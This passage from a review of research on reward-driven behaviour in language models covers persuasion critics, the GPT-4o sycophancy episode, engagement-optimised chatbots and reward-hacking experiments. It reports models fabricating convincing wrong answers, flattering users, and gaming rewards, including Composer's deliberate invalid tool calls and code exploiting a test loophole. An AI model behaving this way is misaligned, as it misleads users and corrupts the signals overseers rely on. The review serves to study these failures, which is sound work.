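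Wen and colleagues replied that the critics' flaws were part of the design. They hadn't told the models to deceive anyone, hadn't trained them on examples of deception and hadn't rewarded it directly. They withheld the passage from the critic to imitate people who have no time to check a long source. They also noted that popular training software often shortens inputs, and that companies with less computing power may have to do the same. They still maintain that the deception was unintended, but accept that intention is a matter of degree.

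Chandna and colleagues object that the paper never mentions these choices. Their objection is slightly unfair in the critic's case, because an appendix lists the critic's inputs and the passage isn't among them, but a reader could easily miss the omission.

The comparison with hurried people also has limits. A 5,000-token passage is about 3,800 words, so someone reading 240 words a minute would get through roughly a fifth of it in three minutes. Three minutes is also enough to look up a quotation or check a name. A critic without the passage can't do either, so it is much easier to fool than a rushed human reader.

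### What survives the re-examination

The re-examination is itself limited because it repaired only one of the three experiments, changed several things at once and involved no human evaluators. Chandna and colleagues also define reward hacking as a rise in the critic's score with a fall in accuracy. Wen and colleagues' main finding, that people accept more of the wrong answers, doesn't depend on a fall in accuracy. The repaired model was still wrong 28% of the time, and nobody has tested whether those wrong answers were more convincing than the ones it gave before training.

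Even so, the reading experiments are poor evidence about RLHF with a well-informed critic, but better evidence about critics that can't check facts. Training with such a critic produced wrong answers that also convinced people who had the passage and had played no part in the training. Experiments with fixed reward models and LLM judges couldn't show this transfer from a model critic to human readers.

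The programming result is better supported. The experiment's code shortened about a third of the problem descriptions and limited each program to 384 tokens, which could have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. Chandna and colleagues suspect that this explains part of the effect, but they would be somewhat surprised if it explained most of it. The critic's main weakness, that it runs only two easy tests, is realistic because it copies how people in the pilot study checked programs. The main reason for caution is that only ten students judged the programs, and the statistical test across those students barely reached significance (p = 0.049).

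Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, but they question how often ordinary RLHF produces misleading behaviour when the generator could earn the same reward by being right. When a generator has the information and ability to find the right answer, honesty may be the easier way to score well. As in Zhou's experiments, the risk should be greater where the model is often wrong and the critic can't tell.

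### A critic trained on changes of opinion

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues built a critic specifically to reward persuasion, which Wen and colleagues' critics weren't meant to do. Across three experiments, they tested how well 19 language models could persuade British adults on 707 political issues. About 42,000 people took part, some of them more than once, which brought the total participant count to 76,977.

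Each participant rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, talked with a model for two to ten turns, and then rated their agreement again. A typical conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. The persuasive effect is the difference between the final ratings of these participants and those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. An effect of 8 means the conversation moved people 8 points towards the policy on average.

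The researchers trained the critic on 56,283 conversations from the first experiment, along with the participants' ratings. They cut each conversation off after every turn to produce many partial ones, then fine-tuned GPT-4o to predict from a partial conversation how persuasive the whole one would be. The model also learned to predict the participant's next message, whether the participant had marked the latest reply as compelling, and how the participant would rate the conversation. These extra tasks helped prevent the critic from just memorising its training data.

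In the second experiment, the generator wrote 12 candidate replies to each of the participant's messages. The critic scored all 12, and the participant saw only the highest-scoring reply. The third experiment used 20 candidates. This is best-of-N sampling at every turn. For 12 candidates, the standard formula gives a KL divergence of about 1.6 per reply, or about 11 over a seven-turn conversation.

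The table shows the persuasive effect of each model with and without the critic. Both experiments included GPT-4.5 and the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, and their figures in the table come from the third.

| Generator | Without the critic | With the critic | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.9 | 9.0 | +51% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 7.6 | 9.8 | +28% |
| GPT-3.5 | 8.4 | 8.1 | −3% |
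| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 8.6 | 8.9 | +3% |
| Grok-3 | 9.1 | 9.7 | +7% |
| GPT-4.5 | 10.5 | 11.8 | +12% |
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 11.8 | 12.7 | +8% |

The widely quoted gain of "as much as 51%" matches the result for the smallest model, whose persuasive effect rose by three points from a low starting value. This made the model, which can run on a laptop, about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The critic added an average of 2.3 points across the two Llama models and both versions of each. It added only 0.6 points for the commercial models across both experiments, and made no measurable difference to them in the second.

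Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the commercial models' candidates were too similar for selection to help much. The arithmetic of best-of-N supports this. If the critic's scores follow a normal distribution, even the best of 20 candidates is on average only 1.9 standard deviations above the mean, so the gain depends mainly on how much the candidates differ. Selection by a critic therefore achieves little when earlier training has reduced the variety of the generator's outputs.

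### Whether the critic changes the generator

Like any best-of-N method, selecting replies leaves the generator's weights unchanged. The selected replies stay in the context and could influence later candidates, but only until the conversation ends. The 51% gain came from the generator and critic together, so it isn't evidence that the generator acquired a disposition to persuade.

The second experiment did include a method that changes weights. Hackenburg and colleagues trained the Llama models to imitate about 9,000 conversations from the first experiment that had shifted opinions more than expected from the participant's background and initial views. This training raised the persuasive effect by only 0.3 points, which could easily be chance. It also made the models' claims more accurate, perhaps because the examples came from stronger models. Adding the critic helped the fine-tuned models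 about as much as it helped the others.

One possible reason for the failure is that a conversation's success is a noisy measure of good technique. A participant who was already wavering may change their mind whatever the model wrote. The critic removes much of this noise by comparing different replies at the same point in the same conversation.

The missing experiment would have trained the generator on the critic's choices, or used reinforcement learning to raise the score the critic gives it. Wei and colleagues used a simulated prosecutor to show that this method can train a lasting habit of persuasion into a model's weights, but no human jurors heard the prosecutor's speeches.

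Training by commercial developers did produce a large change. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version. The researchers' trend predicts a smaller gain from using 100 times as much computing power in pretraining. The newer version's share of accurate claims was also 12.5 points lower. The two versions are thought to be the same size, so OpenAI's later training probably caused the difference. OpenAI hasn't published the details of that training, so we can't tell whether a critic was responsible.

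### More claims and more errors

Instructions to the generator mattered about as much as the critic did. Hackenburg and colleagues compared eight sets of instructions, including telling personal stories, appealing to the participant's moral values and listening at length before arguing. The most effective instruction was to present facts and evidence, which had an effect of 10.6 points, 27% more than the 8.3 points from the basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Moral appeals and long listening did worse than the basic instruction.

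Information density, the researchers' term for the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation, helps explain the difference. Each additional claim was associated with an increase of about 0.3 points in persuasion. The number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all experimental conditions and 75% among the commercial models.

The number of claims seems to explain much less of the critic's effect. Selection added 1.15 claims per conversation for the Llama models. At 0.3 points per claim, that would account for about 0.35 of the 2.3 points gained. The 0.3 estimate is rough because it comes from comparing instructions rather than replies, but it suggests that the critic was also choosing better arguments or wording.

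A language model with web search rated the accuracy of all 466,769 claims, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. It rated 81% of the claims as accurate overall. Most of the changes that made models more persuasive also lowered this share:

| Change | Effect on persuasion | Effect on the share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Adding the critic to Llama models | +2.3 points | −2.2 points |
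| Adding the critic to commercial models (third experiment) | +0.8 points | −0.3 points (not significant) |
| Newer version of GPT-4o instead of the older one | +3.5 points | −12.5 points |
| Training Llama models on successful conversations | +0.3 points (not significant) | +4.9 points |

The instruction to use facts lowered accuracy more than the critic did. Under that instruction, 62% of the claims from the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions. GPT-4.5's accuracy fell from 70% to 56% in the second experiment and from 82% to 72% in the third.

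Other evidence in the study counts against one possible interpretation of these results, that false claims are more persuasive than true ones. In one condition, the researchers told Llama-3.1-405B that it could make up evidence whenever that would work better than the truth. Its claims became slightly less accurate, but it didn't become more persuasive, and may have become less so. Conditions with more false claims also weren't more persuasive once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims.

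*How do AI models persuade?*, the UK AI Security Institute's summary of research it took part in, offers a possible explanation. A model that has to keep producing facts may run out of reliable ones and start using weaker material. If that is right, a persuasion critic increases the number of false claims without rewarding them for being false, and developers could filter them out with little loss of persuasiveness. In Wei and colleagues' simulated trials, however, penalising dishonest and coercive tactics together removed much of the gain in persuasion.

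Although the errors were a by-product, they were numerous in the most persuasive conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues used the model, the instructions, the critic and the use of personal details to predict which conversations would be most persuasive. These had an effect of 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average conversation. They contained 22.5 claims on average, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate, in the average conversation. Someone in one of the most persuasive conversations would therefore have read about seven inaccurate claims instead of about one.

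### Personal details and lasting opinions

In Williams and colleagues' simulations, models learned to treat susceptible users differently. Experiments with people have had mixed results on whether tailoring messages makes them more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues gave some of the models each participant's initial opinion and reasons, and in later experiments also their age, education and politics. They also included these details in the critic's training. Personal details made messages 0.4 points more persuasive on average, and no more than one point for any method.

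*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cites a much larger figure from Salvi and colleagues. In their trial with 900 participants, GPT-4 with personal information had 81.2% higher odds of persuading someone than a human without such information. This comparison changes both the persuader and the information available, so it doesn't isolate the effect of personal information.

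A small average effect doesn't rule out larger effects on a few people. If tailoring moved 2% of participants by an extra 20 points and had no effect on the rest, the average effect would be 0.4 points. The political experiments also used ordinary policy questions, where a person's background may offer little to exploit. Their results are weaker evidence about users who are lonely or in crisis.

A month after the first experiment, participants who had talked with GPT-4o still showed 36–42% of the original effect on their opinions. In one comparison, the effect of a conversation fell from 8.8 points to 3.2, while that of a 200-word written message fell from 6.1 to 3.0, so the conversation's clear initial advantage had almost disappeared. These figures measure how durable the changes in people's opinions were, not whether the generator has a durable disposition.

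The participants were also paid. AISI notes that the most effective conversations were long and full of information, and that people may not choose to have them outside a survey.

### Models against skilled persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with increasingly skilled human persuaders in four experiments covering 18,978 conversations. The models received the fact-based instructions that had worked best before, and the humans competed for cash prizes.

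In the first experiment, the models beat randomly chosen people by 8.2 points and the winners of a persuasion tournament by 5.6. They also beat 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, by 4.6 points. The debaters had chosen the issues themselves and were paid to research them for about eight hours. In another experiment, the models were more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to donate real money to Save the Children.

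For the second experiment, 43 of the debaters came back and trained with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their past conversations. They wrote longer messages with more facts, but the AI still beat them by 4.1 points. The researchers then limited the AI to roughly the debaters' pace, about 51 words per message with a delay of about 92 seconds. In the first experiment, its messages had averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly. The limited version did no better than the coached debaters.

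The results suggest how a generator-critic loop could make a model persuasive without anyone intending it, but they don't show that one did, because these models weren't trained against a persuasion critic for the experiments. Reward models have often given higher scores to long, detailed answers, and a generator trained to write them might also become more persuasive when asked to argue a case. The researchers limited length and speed together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. A direct test would compare the same model's effect on people before and after its preference training.

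### How Google DeepMind tests for manipulation

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) describes how Google DeepMind tested its model Gemini 3 Pro. The nine studies involved 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India, and covered public policy, finance and health. The tests contributed to the safety information Google published about the model.

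The company defines rational persuasion as offering relevant facts and sound reasons that the person can examine, and manipulation as influencing people by bypassing or weakening their ability to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information. By this definition, a conversation full of accurate facts isn't manipulative, even if it changes many people's minds. Wen and colleagues' results are harder to classify. Fabricated evidence misrepresents information, but the definition also requires the influence to be deliberate, and it isn't clear how that applies to a habit a model has learned from a flawed reward.

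Participants first rated their view on a topic from 0 to 100. They then either talked with Gemini for at least five turns or turned over cards with information about the topic. Afterwards they rated their view again and decided whether to commit to an action, first in principle and then with money. In every conversation, Gemini had a hidden goal of arguing for one side. In one condition, it was instructed to use specific manipulative techniques. In the other, it was instructed not to deceive the participant or invent information, but could choose its own techniques.

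Because the cards were also one-sided, the comparison measures how much more Gemini influenced people than biased cards did. This is a stricter baseline than the non-political chat in Hackenburg and colleagues' studies, and the two sets of effects aren't directly comparable. Ethical rules also prevent researchers from causing serious harm, so experiments have to use small losses as a proxy for the damage that regulators worry about.

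Akbulut and colleagues measured how often Gemini used manipulative techniques (propensity) and how much participants' beliefs and actions changed (efficacy). Gemini could use these techniques when instructed to, and talking with it changed what participants believed and did. The results varied by topic and country, so a test on British voters, for example, may not predict much about Indian investors.

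The condition in which Gemini wasn't told to manipulate people comes closest to measuring a disposition, because Gemini had to choose its own techniques. But the hidden goal still gave it a reason to influence people, which it wouldn't normally have when helping someone with a spreadsheet. The tests also assessed only a finished model, so they can't show whether training with a critic made Gemini more manipulative.

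How often a model used manipulative techniques (propensity) didn't consistently predict how well it changed people's minds (efficacy). This matters for much of the research on simulated audiences, which counts suspicious phrases or tactics instead of measuring their effects on people. A critic that penalised manipulative techniques could make them rarer without making the model less persuasive, and only an experiment with human participants would show this.

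## Reports from deployed systems

Experiments with paid participants usually last minutes, but millions of people use deployed chatbots for months, so developers can see which habits take hold. Finding out why is harder, and developers usually have to infer a likely reason from the behaviour. The clearest causal evidence comes from Meta, which trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in how much weight training gave to users' heart reactions. The cause of the flattery in OpenAI's GPT-4o update, the best-known case, is much less certain.

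### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late on 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions, which removed much of the problem. On 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. It gave more detail on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The GPT‑4o update combined changes to user feedback, memory and data freshness, among others, and each had looked beneficial separately. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy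 in check. It also says that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers and so probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

A small change in the weights of the reward signals can turn a reward that discourages flattery into one that encourages it. Suppose a flattering reply scores one point below a plain one on the primary signal and two points above it on the user-feedback signal. If user feedback has 30% of the total weight, the flattering reply scores 0.1 points lower overall. At 40%, it scores 0.2 points higher. With an optimisation pressure of β = 10 and flattery in 5% of replies at the start, the best generator flatters in about 2% of replies at the 30% weight and 28% at the 40% weight. These numbers are invented, since OpenAI hasn't disclosed its weights.

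OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. The company doesn't report retraining the model with one change removed at a time, which would be needed to separate the effect of the thumbs ratings from the effects of the other changes. Restoring the old version showed that something in the update was responsible, but not which part.

Some of the behaviour may also predate the update, which was released in late April. According to The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a syndicated *New York Times* investigation, OpenAI's leaders received a wave of strange emails in March from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had.

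### Why the tests passed it

OpenAI had tested the update in several ways before releasing it. Its offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of prompts, covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and the results generally looked good. None of the evaluations it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered harm by malicious users, rather than cases such as a person wanting reassurance about a bad plan.

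The small number of users who tried the new version in the A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI judges such tests by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so thumbs ratings were part of both the new reward and the test. A generator trained to get thumbs-up ratings should get more of them in an A/B test, whether its answers are better or just more flattering. The experiments with gold models avoided this problem by measuring quality with a score that training didn't use.

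Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off. The company released it anyway because the users had responded positively, and later called this the wrong decision. It said its hands-on testers hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some were more worried about tone and style.

The technology news site The Decoder, summarising the *New York Times* investigation, reports that users returned more often to a candidate model known internally as "HH", which made it the favourite in A/B tests. The team responsible for the model's tone found it too sycophantic and warned against releasing it. This account conflicts with the previous one on whether anyone named the problem before release, but in both, OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response than to its own testers' doubts.

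OpenAI has since said that it will add tests for sycophancy to its release process and let concerns about behaviour block a release even when A/B tests look good. Nearly a year later, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) still said that problems of tone "don't always show up in benchmarks".

### Three chatbots and a heart emoji

Meta ran an experiment close to the one missing for GPT-4o. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a Meta AI chatbot user would give a message a heart, which the app calls a Love reaction. About one message in a thousand receives one. They chose this signal partly because people who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be using the chatbot a week or two later.

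Meta then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. All three gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety a weight of 0.3, and differed only in the weight on the Love reward. It randomly assigned users to the three versions and collected at least a million prompts for each.

| Weight on the Love reward | Change in Love reactions | Replies containing "bye" | Average helpfulness score |
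|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.72% | 1.53 |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% | 1.46 |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% | 1.28 |

The 28% increase amounts to 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages and is very unlikely to be due to chance. The 9.7% increase is less certain. It was only moderately significant (p = 0.034), even though Han and colleagues treated every prompt as independent when many must have come from the same people.

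The chatbot became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but its replies stayed about the same length. It also began to say goodbye too early. Users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart. When a user typed gibberish, the version with the largest Love weight wished them a fantastic day and said goodbye, then did so again after the next line of gibberish.

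The three versions differed only in the weight given to the Love reward, so that reward almost certainly caused these changes. The changes appeared in normal use, with no critic scoring the replies, so the habit was in the models' parameters and passed the weak form of the first durability test. Han and colleagues didn't train the models further to see whether the habit would last.

The paper describes the fall in helpfulness as 4% for the middle version and 16% for the last. Those percentages mean little, because the zero point of a reward model's scale is arbitrary. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 0.25 points means that annotators would prefer the original version's reply about 56% of the time, a real but modest loss. The rate of safety violations rose from 11.4% to about 12.7%.

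Helpfulness may have fallen because it carried less weight in training, rather than because users gave hearts to unhelpful replies. Han and colleagues found that the Love and helpfulness rewards generally rose together, but adding a Love weight of 0.3 cut helpfulness's share of the total weight from 70% to 54%. They suggest that optimising for hearts left less room for optimising anything else. This result makes OpenAI's explanation of GPT-4o, that a new signal diluted an older one, more plausible.

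### Chatbots trained for engagement

Training the chatbot to earn hearts led it to end conversations, which is nearly the opposite of attention-seeking. Both trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. Rewarding continued conversation should have a different effect. The company Chai Research tested such a reward on its app, where people chat with characters that act as friends, mentors or fictional figures.

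Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, trained small reward models on signals that users gave without being asked. In the simplest version, a message counted as engaging if the user replied to it. The chatbot, a 6-billion-parameter model trained further on novels, wrote four candidate replies to each message, and the user saw the one the reward model scored highest. A reward model trained on 24 million examples made conversations 50% longer than with the chatbot alone, and each tenfold increase in the data added about 11 percentage points. The best system made conversations up to 70% longer and raised the number of users who stayed with the app by more than 30%.

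Choosing the best of four candidates is a light form of pressure, yet it had a large effect on real users. It left the generator's weights unchanged, so it created no disposition. Irvine and colleagues planned to alternate between training the generator and training the reward model, which could have created one. Conversations may have grown longer because the characters had become better company or because they had become better at drawing out one more message, and conversation length can't distinguish between these explanations.

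Meta later built a full training loop of this kind for the characters that users create on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model. The main critic was a reward model trained on annotators' choices of the more engaging reply. After each release, the team collected new conversations, updated the reward model and trained the next generator.

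Seven of the eight versions released to the public increased engagement in week-long A/B tests. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth, which measures how regularly people used the characters, and 19.4% in depth, which measures how much active users did. Nie and colleagues don't say which activity they counted. Some of the gain came from new features. For example, breadth rose by 2.1% with the version in which characters began sending pictures without being asked, though that version included other improvements.

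The exception, version 12, is a rare public example of overoptimisation in a product. The reward model trained on users' conversations gave version 12's replies a 70.7% win rate over the previous version's, well above the usual 50–65%. A second reward model, trained on conversations inside the company, gave them a win rate of only 43.7%. With real users, depth fell by 2.9% and breadth didn't change. Nie and colleagues now treat a win rate above 65% as a warning. The precaution is sensible, but they derived the threshold from eight releases, only one of which failed.

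Over the 15 versions, the share of replies with a positive tone rose from about 45% to 60%, and the share that lectured the user fell from about 25% to under 18%. Average length stayed between 50 and 65 tokens. Emojis became much more common in versions 11 and 12, after which the team changed its guidelines and data to reduce them. Nie and colleagues describe the process as self-correcting, but this correction depended on people noticing the emojis and intervening. The share of replies with emojis was still more than three times as high in the last version as in the first. Version 11 was one of the most successful releases, so emojis alone don't explain why version 12 failed.

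The reward may not have been the only source of the emojis. In one experiment, Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from replies before the reward model scored them, so emojis couldn't directly raise the score. The average number per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. The researchers conclude that the generator copied the style of earlier messages in its training conversations, many of them written by older versions of it. This is plausible, but the reward model could still have given higher scores to an excitable style that tends to come with emojis.

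Nie and colleagues also explain why they did not use thumbs ratings as a direct reward in reinforcement learning. Users often skip the rating when the chatbot asks a clarifying question and give it when they get a final answer, so a critic trained on ratings scores long answers above questions. Many users also give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when thanks and good wishes are common, so the critic learns to reward flattery. They connect this to the sycophancy in ChatGPT. The same pattern produced the early goodbyes in the Love experiment. Their account of how thumbs ratings could have made GPT-4o flattering is more specific than OpenAI's.

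The clearest complaints about attention-seeking concern a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.3 Instant. The news aggregator Particle.news reports that users objected to replies ending with phrases such as "you'll never believe". OpenAI released an update to make these endings less common. A reward like Chai's would favour such phrases, but a model could also pick them up from its instructions or example conversations, so the complaints don't show that a critic was responsible.

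### Two exploits in a coding tool

*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a much faster loop at Cursor, which makes programming software. Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on rewards derived from how users respond to the model's work, and can release a new version every five hours.

Cursor's model Composer often has to call a tool, for instance to read a file. The training system originally discarded any example that contained an invalid tool call. Composer began to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could not lower its reward. Cursor fixed this by counting examples with invalid calls as failures.

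The other exploit, asking clarifying questions, looked more like polite behaviour. Part of Composer's reward depended on the code it edited, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write, so it began to ask questions instead of making risky edits. Some of the questions were useful, but the reward never gave the model a reason to stop asking, and the share of responses with edits fell sharply until Cursor changed the reward.

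These explanations are more convincing than most because each identifies a specific flaw in the reward. In the second case, Cursor also reports that editing stabilised after the change. Neither exploit made the output extreme or persuasive. The second shows that a live reward can lead a model to ask too many questions as well as too few.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is more likely to be caught in a live product, because people who are trying to get work done notice when a model cheats. This seems right for programming, where broken code soon causes trouble. But users can correct a critic only when they can tell that an answer is bad, and many GPT-4o users liked its flattery, so their feedback didn't protect them from it.

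### Goblins and gremlins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) is the most detailed public account of how a reward in one setting can change a model's behaviour elsewhere. Soon after releasing GPT-5.1 in November 2025, OpenAI investigated complaints that the model was oddly overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins in its responses asked that the check include those words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the release, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The habit seemed harmless but became much more noticeable in GPT-5.4.

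The words were concentrated in "Nerdy", one of several personalities that users could choose for ChatGPT. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT. Its instructions were to use playful language, which, rather than training, could explain part of the difference.

To look for a cause in training, OpenAI compared the rewards for outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with the rewards for other outputs on the same task. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the creature outputs higher in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked. A reward unrelated to creature mentions would do so in roughly half. The covariance theorems give a reason to run a similar check before training starts. OpenAI doesn't give the size of the score gap, so we can't calculate how quickly the words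 should have spread.

Training applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present. During training, OpenAI tracked how often the words appeared with and without those instructions, and the rate rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases. For example, if it tripled in Nerdy replies, it nearly tripled in ordinary ones, from a much lower starting point. If the model had learned the habit only for Nerdy prompts, the ordinary rate would have stayed the same. Training seems instead to have multiplied the odds of mentioning a creature by a similar factor everywhere.

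The words then entered the training data. OpenAI uses some of its models' outputs as examples for later training, and it found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the examples prepared for GPT-5.5. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons also appeared suspiciously often, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate. A model trained to imitate such examples becomes more likely to use the words, and its outputs can then add more of them to later training data.

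OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words from its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It never launched with the Nerdy personality but still mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. When employees noticed the habit in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the company added an instruction to suppress it.

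The habit was durable in the basic sense that it appeared in public use, where the model received no reward for it. We don't know whether it would have survived further training towards another goal. Mentions in GPT-5.4 fell once users could no longer choose Nerdy. The model's weights presumably stayed the same, so many of the earlier mentions depended on Nerdy's instructions.

The evidence is strongest for the second test, whether a habit appears on prompts where it was never rewarded. OpenAI measured the increase on ordinary prompts during training. Another reward might also have favoured the words slightly, and ruling that out would require training a copy of the model without the Nerdy reward. OpenAI's wording, that the evidence "suggests" transfer, is therefore fair.

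GPT-5.5 appears to meet the third test, which is whether the habit persists in a later model. The creature words in its training examples are an obvious possible source. But its training began before OpenAI identified the faulty reward, so that reward may also have reinforced the habit directly. The case therefore shows that the habit continued into a new model, but not that imitation alone caused it.

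The case is useful because mentions of goblins are easy to count, though they are neither persuasive nor obviously attention-seeking. If a reward for warmth in one personality made a model slightly more flattering everywhere, the change would be much harder to notice, because no single word would reveal it.

### Kimi K2's critic

Kimi K2, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, was trained partly on its own judgments. For mathematics, programming and similar tasks, a program could check its answers. For creative writing and open-ended questions, K2 wrote several replies to each prompt. K2 also acted as the critic, comparing the replies in pairs and ranking them. Training then reinforced the replies that scored above the average for that prompt.

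The critic first learned to judge from a mixture of public and in-house preference data. During reinforcement learning, it used three sets of written criteria. The core criteria were clarity, engaging conversation and an objective tone without unwarranted flattery. A second set was meant to prevent reward hacking, for example by forbidding replies that open with praise such as "Good question!" or that explain why they are good replies. Human annotators wrote the third set for particular kinds of prompt.

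Moonshot also kept updating the critic with K2's latest attempts at the checkable tasks. If K2 writes one right and one wrong solution to a maths problem, for example, the known answer shows which one the critic should prefer. Moonshot wanted this training to improve the critic's judgment on tasks with no right answer, and to keep its standards up to date as K2 changed. The known answers give the critic an outside check that ordinary self-judging loops lack, but only on the checkable tasks. Learning to spot wrong sums won't necessarily make the critic better at spotting writing that is elegant but empty.

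Moonshot's developers warn that the criteria may favour replies that sound confident and assertive even when a question is ambiguous or subjective. The rules discourage disclaimers and hedges such as "I might be wrong", and the criteria reward direct, single answers when a user asks for a recommendation or an explanation. K2 may therefore sometimes overstate its certainty, though the developers don't report how often this happens. They suggest that future criteria could handle uncertainty more carefully.

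### What companies publish

Companies decide which of these episodes the public hears about. OpenAI had to explain GPT-4o because its users had already noticed the flattery, and the goblins made an amusing story. A company has less reason to describe a habit that is profitable and hard to notice, such as a slight tendency to keep lonely users talking. The lack of published cases is therefore weak evidence that such habits are rare.

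The figures companies publish also tend to measure what matters to them. Meta and Chai tracked reactions, conversation length and return visits, but an increase in any of these could reflect a better product or a more manipulative one. Most of Meta's tests of its characters lasted a week. None of these figures shows whether people came to hold more false beliefs or were better off after using the chatbots.

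The reports on GPT-4o and the creature words also lack the control group needed to show that a particular reward caused a habit. An A/B test compares users of two finished models. To isolate the reward's effect, a company has to train a second model that is identical except for that reward, as Han and colleagues did. For the creature words, OpenAI could train one copy of GPT-5.5 on the original examples and another on filtered ones, with the Nerdy reward removed from both. These comparisons don't necessarily require training a whole model from scratch. Each reinforcement-learning run in the Love experiment took 256 processors one to two days, which any large AI company can afford.

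## Experiments on whether learned behaviour lasts and spreads

OpenAI's account of the creature words suggests that a habit can spread well beyond the prompts that rewarded it, but only a controlled experiment can rule out other causes. In such experiments, a trained habit usually fades within a few dozen training steps once the reward penalizes it, but it can return quickly and sometimes survives in situations that resemble the original training. Nearly all of this evidence comes from models that cheat on programming tests or give harmful advice, so it applies to persuasion and attention-seeking mostly by analogy.

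### When the reward turns against the habit

In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) tested persistence most directly. They rewarded a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model for writing programs that passed an incomplete set of tests with three loopholes. One loophole let a program return an object that counts as equal to anything, so it always matched the right answer. A complete set of tests, which didn't affect the reward, showed which programs worked. The researchers called a program a hack if it passed at least 80% of the flawed tests and under 10% of the complete ones. By about step 164, hacks made up a quarter of the model's programs.

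At about step 180, when the hack rate was 40%, the researchers copied the model and trained the copies with different rewards. When the complete tests determined the reward, the hack rate fell to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%. After 80 steps of this training, the researchers brought back the flawed tests, and the hack rate reached 25% again in 22 steps.

Beigi and colleagues compare these 22 steps with the original 164 and report a 7.5-fold acceleration. That overstates the effect, because the model barely hacked for most of the first 164 steps. A fairer comparison, using their own data, is with some models that had never hacked much but could already explain the loopholes. Fewer than 5% of these models' programs were hacks, but the rate reached about 37% only 20 steps later. Honest training therefore seems to have returned the model to the stage just before hacking becomes frequent,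 rather than to its original state.

To test whether the model could explain hacks, Beigi and colleagues showed it a fixed set of them and asked whether each program solved the task, whether the tests would accept it, and why. Throughout the honest training, the model fully explained more than 70% of the hacks. This ability would account for the habit's fast return, although a model that can explain a loophole won't necessarily use it. Under a random reward, the share it fully explained fell from 74% to about 15%, but that training may also have made the model worse at explaining code in general.

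When the researchers blocked two of the three loopholes, the model switched to the remaining one, and 60 steps later between 49% and 61% of its programs exploited it.

Good conduct can fade in the same way. In *Alignment by Socialization* (2026), small simulated learners learned rules of conduct from humans and then trained in a setting that rewarded only finishing the task. Among networks that learned only from new experience, the probability of breaking the rules rose from under 1% to 99.9% within 500 generations. Networks that also replayed their earlier experience largely kept the behaviour they had learned, including its lapses. In one case they almost never broke the rules, and in another they broke them about 12% of the time in one set of situations.

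### Relearning is faster than learning

In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) trained open models to show a trait, such as giving safe answers or writing positive film reviews. They then trained the models to do the opposite, and finally repeated the first stage. In all three stages, the models learned by imitating examples, with no critic.

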